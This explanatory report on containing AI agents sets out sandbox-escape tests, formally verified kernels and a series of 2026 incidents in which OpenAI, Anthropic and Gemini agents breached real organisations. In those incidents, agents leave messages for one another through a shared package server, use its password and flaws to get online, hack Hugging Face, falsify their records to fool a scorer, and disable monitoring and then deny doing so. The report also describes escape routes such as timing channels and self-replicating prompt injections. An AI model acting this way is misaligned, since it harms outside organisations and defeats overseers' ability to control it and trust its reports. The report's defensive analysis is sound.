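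Stuxnet is the best-known example of software crossing an air gap. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and investigators think people carried the program in on USB drives, probably without knowing it. It also exploited several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

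Stuxnet is imperfect evidence about AI containment because it broke into an isolated system rather than out of one. Its makers could use the outside world to gather information and prepare. An AI on an air-gapped machine would have to prepare its escape without seeing the computers it was trying to reach, and would depend on somebody to carry the result out. Researchers do have to carry out the AI's output to use it, but they can inspect it first. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that attackers can sometimes breach air-gapped systems with ingenuity or a bit of assistance, and that people often remain the most vulnerable part of any system.

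The most encouraging evidence comes from cloud computing. For about 20 years, the largest cloud companies have rented virtual machines to huge numbers of customers, including criminals, often running different customers' machines on the same hardware. No attacker is widely reported to have broken out of one of these machines and into another customer's. As far as the public knows, then, isolation software that specialists maintain closely has held up well against human attackers.

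There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this record. Most attackers had no need to look for an escape flaw, because stealing a password was usually easier. Anyone who had a working escape would want to keep it secret, and a company that discovered one might do the same. James Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that OpenAI and Anthropic could very easily have kept quiet about their own agents' breaches in 2026.

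During the July 2026 breach, an agent used sandboxes hosted by the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), said that a customer had left those sandboxes open to anyone on the internet and that nothing had compromised the company's isolation. If that's right, the incident didn't test Modal's isolation, so it doesn't show whether the agent could have broken it.

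### Two tests with AI agents

In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that advanced models told to escape from software containers could reliably exploit common set-up errors but solved none of AISI's hardest scenarios. In the Trail of Bits test that August, GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine even after the researcher had rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code.

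AISI used 18 scenarios and estimated that the hardest would take an experienced professional one to two hours. LinuxInsider reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, each escaped about half the time. Every escape in AISI's test used a previously disclosed flaw, which suggests that installing updates promptly would have stopped many of them. But AISI built its public scenarios around known types of flaw, so models had little reason to look for new ones. In the Trail of Bits test, the model did have to find new flaws for its last escape, which took about 12 hours of mostly independent work.

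The two tests make it unwise to assume that fully updated software will contain a model with advanced hacking skills. They don't measure how fast models' ability to escape is growing, because they used different models, barriers and time limits.

AISI also found that models escaped more often when they had more computing power to reason with. Each doubling of computing power raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Limiting how long an agent can run therefore also helps contain it. Trail of Bits recommends such limits. It also recommends starting each session in a clean environment, so that the agent can't build on what it did in earlier sessions.

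In both tests, researchers asked the models to escape, so the results show what models can do, not how often they would try. In the Trail of Bits test, the researcher also restarted his computer whenever the model crashed it, and the model carried on. An operator watching for escapes would instead treat the crash as an alarm and stop the agent, so the same virtual machine might be safer with good monitoring than in the test.

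Some security specialists think escapes owe more to poor sandboxes than to clever models. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable hacking tools could have managed an escape like that of OpenAI's agents. He thinks the agents' escape surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. The TechRadar article similarly argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. AISI's results support this view when it comes to set-up errors. The Trail of Bits result is harder to explain this way, because the researcher set up his last virtual machine more carefully than most programmers would.

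### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies jointly warned about AI-enabled hacking. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported their view that organisations had only months to prepare. But the letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also describes a "defenders' window", in which AI helps people fix weaknesses that have built up for years. Many signatories sell AI or security products that defenders might buy, so they have a commercial interest in this message.

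The two halves of the letter are consistent, because a tool that finds flaws helps whoever acts on its findings first. An attacker has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else, distribute it, and get people to install it. AI can greatly speed up the early steps without speeding up the later ones much.

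Mozilla was well placed to act quickly when it fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, because it controls the browser's code and can send updates straight to users. Other software reaches users through more intermediaries. The Trail of Bits researcher was running an older edition of the Debian operating system, which he liked for its stability. That edition lacked some fixes that developers had already written, in one case because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is, leaving every computer without the fix exposed. The researcher concluded that rapid updates had become necessary.

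Such delays also happen at large AI developers. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that after OpenAI's agents overwhelmed a machine in July 2026, the company rebuilt it without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

Still, containing a model should be easier than protecting the whole internet. A developer controls both the model and the computer it runs on. It can remove features, install a fix the same day, and stop every agent in the meantime, while a hospital might have to keep old equipment running for years. The developer can also have its existing models attack a barrier many times before putting a new model behind it.

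If the new model is a better hacker than every human and AI that has checked the barrier, it may find a flaw they all missed. Letting an older model search for longer should help, given AISI's results on computing power. But AISI also found that smaller models did much worse as escapes required more steps, so extra time may not make up for a large difference in ability. The developer could instead have the new model check the barrier, but would first need to put the model in some container.

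The size of the improvement between models therefore matters. If each new model is only a little better than the last, the old model will have found most of the flaws the new one could exploit, and developers can fix them in time. A sudden jump in ability would leave developers with isolation software that no comparable attacker had tested. They would also find it harder to notice beforehand that they needed something better.

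### What the seL4 proof guarantees

Testing can reveal flaws in a program, but it can't show that none remain. For at least part of a barrier, developers can instead use formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program behaves as a precise specification says it should for every possible input. If the proof's assumptions are true, the proved property holds however capable the attacker is.

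The best-known example is the kernel seL4. Its developers, at the Australian research centre NICTA, completed the first version of their proof in 2009. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only what a kernel must, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Other software, including the code that controls disks and network cards, runs outside the kernel with limited permissions. This kept the kernel to about 8,700 lines of C code, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines.

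The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification describes what the kernel should do, such as when one program may send a message to another.
2. A more detailed model describes how the kernel does it.
3. The C code is the program itself.

The team proved that the C code can do only what the detailed model allows, and that the detailed model can do only what the specification allows. A program called a proof assistant checked each step. The proof rules out crashes and many common programming errors, including writing outside the intended memory, which is a frequent cause of escapes. The team also found more than 100 bugs that earlier testing had missed.

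Matching the specification would be of little use if the specification allowed programs to interfere with one another, so the team later proved that, in a correctly configured system, a program can't change data without permission to change it or read data without permission to read it. This is close to what Lampson wanted in 1973.

The original proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two to write the kernel. About nine of the 20 went to methods and tools that other projects could reuse, leaving about 11 for verifying 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying Linux's 30 million lines would take about 38,000 person-years, and probably more because the parts of a large program interact, so nobody is going to verify Linux this way. AI may reduce the work, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a proof assistant would check it. They would still have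 to make sure that the specification matched what they intended.

A developer who used seL4 to contain an AI would be relying on several assumptions:

- **The hardware follows its specification.** The 2018 flaws showed that processors can leak data in ways their users never expected.
- **The unverified code is correct.** This includes the code that starts the kernel and a small amount written in the processor's own instructions. The 2009 proof also relied on the compiler, which translates C into those instructions, though later work removed this assumption for some processors.
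- **Devices can't bypass the kernel.** Some network cards and graphics processors can write directly to memory, so the system has to restrict them.
- **People have set the permissions correctly.** The kernel will faithfully enforce a rule that gives an agent access to the internet.

Timing is the largest remaining gap for confinement. The proof about reading data covers information a program could find in memory, but not what it could infer from how long operations take. One program could still signal to another by affecting the speed of a shared cache, as OpenAI's agents did when researchers asked them to. Researchers have designed ways for seL4 to divide up or clear the shared parts of a processor when it switches between programs. These methods need more hardware support than many processors provide.

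An experiment by the US defence research agency DARPA suggests that the proof is useful in practice. Engineers used seL4 to separate the programs on an unmanned helicopter's computer, and professional hackers started with control of one. They could crash that program but couldn't break out into the rest of the system. The hackers were human, though, and the system had a narrow job. An AI agent that browses websites and installs software would need far more code around it. But with a design like this, a flaw in that code should give the agent only the permissions of the component with the flaw.

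### Isolated agents that share a service

Even perfect sandboxes don't prevent agents from influencing one another through a service they are all allowed to use. Green gives the 2026 breaches as an example. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but all got software packages through the same server, which they used to leave messages for one another.

Green, whom Willison quotes, explains that agents left each other instructions in this shared package store that changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. An ordinary worm usually needs a software flaw in each computer it infects, while a worm made of instructions would need only an agent that reads a message, follows it and passes it on. Green thinks the same thing could happen outside training, with people's personal agents passing instructions through email,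 Slack or shared documents.

Even a verified kernel would allow such a message, because both agents have permission to use the service. A developer could give each agent its own copy of the packages, so that nothing one agent writes reaches another. That works for software packages, but an email agent that can't receive messages from other people's agents would be much less useful. According to Green, OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI reads. Nobody had yet seen one spread outside a test when he wrote in September 2026.

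## What the AI agent breaches of 2026 show

The package server that Green described was at the centre of the best-documented breach of 2026. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents used it to leave messages for one another, then to reach the internet, and finally to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff noticed parts of this several times before the break-in.

### Warning signs from May

Many of the sandboxes where OpenAI trained and tested agents had no internet access. The agents could still fetch software from the company's internal package server, which could go online to get new packages.

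According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble began with tasks that agents had no legitimate way to finish. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent attacked the package server to try to get online. The attack failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent was missing a file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, agents began finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared password for the server.

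By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly with the help of each other's notes. OpenAI then had three chances to react:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
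- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared password and blocked the routes it knew about.

It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The staff who answered the June alarm had already identified the board, but that information didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

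### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. From 11 to 13 July, agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face. They used login details that people had accidentally published and flaws in Hugging Face's software that its engineers didn't know about. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

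Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm inside OpenAI drew attention to the agents, which by then were taking administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and about eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet.

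California has since sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, its own alarm came first. The two accounts differ on how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, but in both, Hugging Face found the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

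Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to Greenblatt (2026). Both models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. They also lacked the standard instructions and the separate model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products.

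These omissions seem to have mattered a great deal. In its own preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its usual product set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. If the same reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part.

### How isolated agents came to cooperate

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the rebuilt message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands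 of agents, so most never used the board. If it launched 20,000, about 6% did.

The agents that went looking for help were usually working on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would check how they got each answer. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the cheat would have passed. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions.

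Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent handed out about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active.

Communication between agents makes containment harder because one discovery can free many of them. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, but on average only two will. If the first can tell the others, every agent that reads the message has a way out, so the escapes are no longer independent.

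OpenAI traces the habit to training. It trains its models to work in teams through an approved tool, and thinks some models generalised from this to using any shared service they could find. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. Training had also rewarded agents for getting around faulty set-ups. One agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time, and earned a reward.

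The agents also tried to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, an agent succeeded in making it look as if it had run a different command. These attempts were small and obvious, and the reviewers didn't see agents alter the original records behind the transcripts. The agents mostly aimed to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

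METR took no payment for its review, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important without acknowledgement. But OpenAI set the dates under review and could withhold non-public information. The reviewers also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's planned remedies, so no independent party has reported on them.

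### Incidents in other organisations' tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

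A similar mistake occurred when Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, tested OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into that website through a basic flaw, apparently because it thought the site was part of the exercise. Irregular reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 July and has also described related incidents involving other laboratories' models. This case is poor evidence that models disregard boundaries, since the model had good reason to think it was acting within them. It does show that serious harm can result when the operator and the model both wrongly believe that the model is contained.

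The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July and asked them to break into three simulated networks. The institute wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, but it didn't tell them which uses of the internet were allowed. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the institute later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, which included opening accounts with outside companies, and models from another laboratory took the other 17. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the second model involved.

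The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%.

Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That description is too general to show whether a barrier failed or never existed.

### Disclosures since September

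In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not made the episode public. On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for reporting such behaviour, along with six further reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

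Four days later, an agent built on an experimental OpenAI model also escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the agent slipped past a network filter. California alleges that OpenAI detected the breach within minutes, but that nothing automatically stopped the run, which continued for two more hours before people intervened.

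On 3 and 6 October, OpenAI's coding agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch them misbehaving, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. In the first incident, an employee had told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent used this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent removed monitoring from a program and then told the user that it hadn't. Neither incident affected an outside organisation.

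The latest known case involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Google didn't run the test. A research company called Trajectory Labs wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task, so it asked them to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report, says that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the test the problems supposedly came from. Epoch AI noticed the probing but couldn't independently confirm which model was involved. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and found their way back to the real one.

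### Sorting the cases

The cases with enough detail to classify fall into three groups. An agent may break a boundary that was in force, pass through a gap that operators left by mistake, or misuse access that operators gave it on purpose.

| Boundary | Case | Main cause | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | OpenAI agents reach the internet, from 26 May | Flaw in the package server | An OpenAI team, in late May |
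| Broken | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Further flaws in the same server and at Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Broken | Takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | Unfixed kernel flaw and keys that agents had left behind | OpenAI |
| Broken | OpenAI training run, 20 September | Gap in network filtering | OpenAI, within minutes |
| Missing | Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed it |
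| Missing | OpenAI models at Irregular, July | Misconfigured test | Irregular |
| Permitted but misused | Message board on OpenAI's package server, from May | Shared server and password | An OpenAI team, in late May |
| Permitted but misused | UK AI Security Institute, 25–28 July | Open internet access without clear rules | The institute, after three days |
| Permitted but misused | Trajectory Labs, 20 October | Open internet access and an impossible task | Epoch AI |

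The German wiki belongs among the cases that outsiders brought to light, but it is unclear which kind of boundary failed.

Operators often noticed activity on their own networks, but Hugging Face and Epoch AI both detected agents that somebody else was running. Any plan that relies on the operator to catch an escape is weaker for this reason, because the clearest signs may appear on a system the operator can't see. Noticing the activity also didn't always stop it. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the agents still attacked Hugging Face in July.

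### Would ordinary security practice have been enough?

California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Many security specialists would say something similar about the other cases. In October, three US government bodies published ten voluntary practices for running such tests. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the practices include attacking one's own safeguards before relying on them and sending all of an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, neither of which is new in computer security.

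The table mostly supports this view. Somebody needed to check that the agents were offline before the misconfigured tests started. An allowlist would have restricted the agents at the AI Security Institute and Trajectory Labs to the tools they needed, though with some loss of realism. Installing an update would have fixed the kernel flaw behind the takeover on 19 July.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI couldn't have patched flaws that nobody had reported, but it could have given each agent a separate copy of the packages on a server with no internet connection. It could also have stopped the tests in May, June or early July. Maintaining alarms and acting on them is ordinary practice too, so better practice would probably have prevented or cut short eight of the nine cases. The exception is the September escape, which came after OpenAI had begun strengthening its barriers.

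Eight out of nine is a generous score, because precautions look more obvious in hindsight. Agents may also keep going after one route is closed. OpenAI withdrew the shared password in July, and within two days agents had found another way to leave messages. The Trajectory Labs agents also looked for new routes when researchers blocked the first. Ordinary practice may be enough against an attacker who looks for the easiest target, but these agents had only one target and a lot of time.

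### If leading laboratories fail, can anyone succeed?

A pessimist can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have money, security staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment. Irregular specialises in this kind of test, and the AI Security Institute is part of a government. If they can't keep up ordinary security, it is unrealistic to expect it from thousands of less careful organisations. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by KPBS, gave this view some support by replying that the lawsuit singled out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

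Capable agents also make ordinary mistakes more dangerous. OpenAI warns in its technical report that a group of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. Networks keep changing, and people introduce gaps by accident.

But four of the nine cases involve the same package server at OpenAI, so they are better seen as one bad design with several consequences than as four separate containment failures. In several other cases, the operators never tried to impose a technical limit, so those cases can't show whether such limits work. The AI Security Institute's agents, for example, went beyond their instructions but didn't bypass a technical limit.

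These cases therefore show that leading laboratories *did not* maintain ordinary security while they underestimated how dangerous their agents were, not that they cannot. Breaches that happen after a laboratory has understood the danger and tried to fix it would be better evidence of whether they can, and so far there is one clear example.

### OpenAI's remedies and the September escape

After July, OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment altogether. Its August plan assumes that agents will sometimes break through a barrier, and tries to ensure that this doesn't get them far:

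- Risky code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the machine and another around the larger cluster.
- Risky runs may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service. They can use only a cached service for web material.
- Agents and the services they use should be unable to change their own network limits.
- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the environment to look for weaknesses.
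- Monitoring programs read the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape. They should alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the run.

OpenAI also planned to change its training so that models would be less inclined to cheat or follow other agents' bad ideas. It claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with the July incident in mind, so catching that incident is an easy test.

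The escape on 20 September was a harder test, and the results were mixed. The network barrier failed, which counts against the measures meant to keep agents in. Detection was far better than in July, taking OpenAI minutes instead of days. But the response was too slow. If California's account is right, the agent kept running for two hours after detection, well beyond OpenAI's own limits. In July, agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a two-hour delay can matter.

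The September incident is only limited evidence about whether the whole plan works, for two reasons. First, OpenAI described many of the changes in August as work in progress, including a system that would end a test if staff didn't answer an alert, and some may not have covered this training run yet. Second, the known damage was slight. The agent reached a chatbot, but nobody has reported that it broke into anything. Defence in depth is supposed to limit damage in this way. But the last layer was a person who took two hours to act, and OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing some of its work and then moving its most advanced training offline.

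The monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's written reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. A monitor that mainly reads an agent's reasoning would then have less information, although it could still track what the agent does. The October incidents point to a second weakness, that OpenAI's coding agents could edit the monitoring itself.

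### What nobody has counted

These are only the cases that were disclosed or discovered. According to the complaint in California's November lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents and had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI accounts for most of the public record, possibly because it has disclosed more or because others have looked less hard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover events like these.

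Many of the cases also come from hacking tests in which operators had deliberately removed safeguards. They show what models may do in those conditions, but are much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would try to escape. The problem isn't confined to hacking tests, since the September escape happened during training and the October monitoring incidents happened during everyday coding work. There are too few cases outside hacking tests to estimate a rate.

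The largest gap is that no laboratory has published how many of its runs stayed within their boundaries. Eighty failures in 8,000 runs would be one in 100, which no operator could accept. Eighty in eight million would be one in 100,000, although that could still be too many for a system able to do lasting harm. The AI Security Institute's ten runs in 122 are a rare case with a known total, but its agents were breaking a limit set in their instructions, so the figure doesn't measure how often a sandbox fails. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically. To measure containment, they would also have to log the times an agent tested a barrier and didn't get through.

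## Whether a model can be kept from learning something

Isolation software and network limits have to contain a model that can use everything it has already learned. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face partly because they knew a great deal about breaking into computers before the test began. A developer could instead try to keep a model from learning such skills.

A developer can intervene at three points to keep a model from learning something. Before training, it can remove chosen material from the training text, which is called data filtering. After training, it can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Once the model is in use, the developer can limit the documents, search results and stored memories that the model reads.

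Researchers have mostly studied these measures as protection against people who might ask a model to help them build a weapon, so most of the experiments withhold knowledge of biology or medicine. Containment is concerned instead with what the system itself might do with the knowledge. A model that had never read about virtual machines, for example, would presumably find it harder to break out of one. The experiments are still relevant because they show whether a model continues to lack the knowledge withheld from it.

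### How data filtering works

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to be automatic and cheap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, set out to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They worked with related but fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in. Their method had five steps:

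1. A language model read 24,453 scientific documents on the subject and listed key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the collection.
3. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, scored the remaining documents. The filter removed those that scored above a threshold.
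4. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on the filtered collection, repeating a little of it so that the model read as much text as it would have without the filter.
5. They compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on everything.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers preferred losing harmless documents to keeping harmful ones. One version of their filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search flagged, and the other used the classifier only in a final stage of training.

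A stricter threshold for flagging documents would miss fewer hazardous ones but discard more useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. At that threshold, it would remove 9,800 of every 10,000 hazardous documents, along with about 12,500 harmless ones.

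### Two experiments from 2025

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To test what the models knew, they started with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. They therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

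The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, though by less than the best unlearning methods did. The researchers saw no drop in scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 305 million tokens (words or word fragments) of it, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood. That is about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't much, but they think good text may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

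Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin above guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in other subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology. They gave the model's size only as "medium" and didn't test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

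The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had language models write some. The classifier that did best on these needed too much compute to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second step after one that needed less. The combination slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge, perhaps because real training documents differ from invented ones. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered text and testing what the model knows, not by the classifier's test scores.

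Developers rarely publish such comparisons for their products. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI did say it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the data for an open-weight model it released that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that found the model's filtering ineffective. It adds that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

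### Whether filtering improves with scale

The main studies of 2026 used models smaller than 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them at several sizes to look for a trend. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because an article about farming may contain a single sentence about disease.

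Token filtering worked much better, and the effect grew with model size. The largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored around chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology and about the same in other subjects. Some still answered medical questions fluently. One answer listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease, so a filtered model may give a confident wrong answer about a subject rather than no answer.

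*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than the smaller filtered models. Absolute ability matters more for containment, because a system that knows enough to get through a barrier is dangerous even if an unfiltered version would know far more.

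Roland and colleagues tested an alternative to filtering that confines sensitive knowledge to removable parts of the model. They add a small group of artificial neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, mainly the virology neurons learn from it, and the developer can delete them afterwards. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, because the developer can keep or delete each group. The method worked about as well as filtering, and better when half of the training data had no labels, because unlabelled virology text still mostly trained the virology neurons.

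The method would let a developer give vetted scientists a version of the model that the public doesn't get. But the complete model has to exist before anyone can delete part of it, so the developer must contain that model too. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in any of its products. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

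Filtering may not work for computer security. Casper and colleagues conclude that it seems to work for whole fields of science, but less well for niche scientific topics. They leave open whether it can work for abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive and defensive hacking. An agent trying to escape would need this knowledge, but so does a programmer's assistant, which can't fix a memory error without understanding it. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their four subjects, but they measured how well models predicted text about it, not whether the models could break into systems.

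### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

Filtering training data can't remove what an existing model has already learned, and retraining a large model is very expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. A typical method disrupts the model's internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The model then fails tests on that subject, but this doesn't prove that the information is gone.

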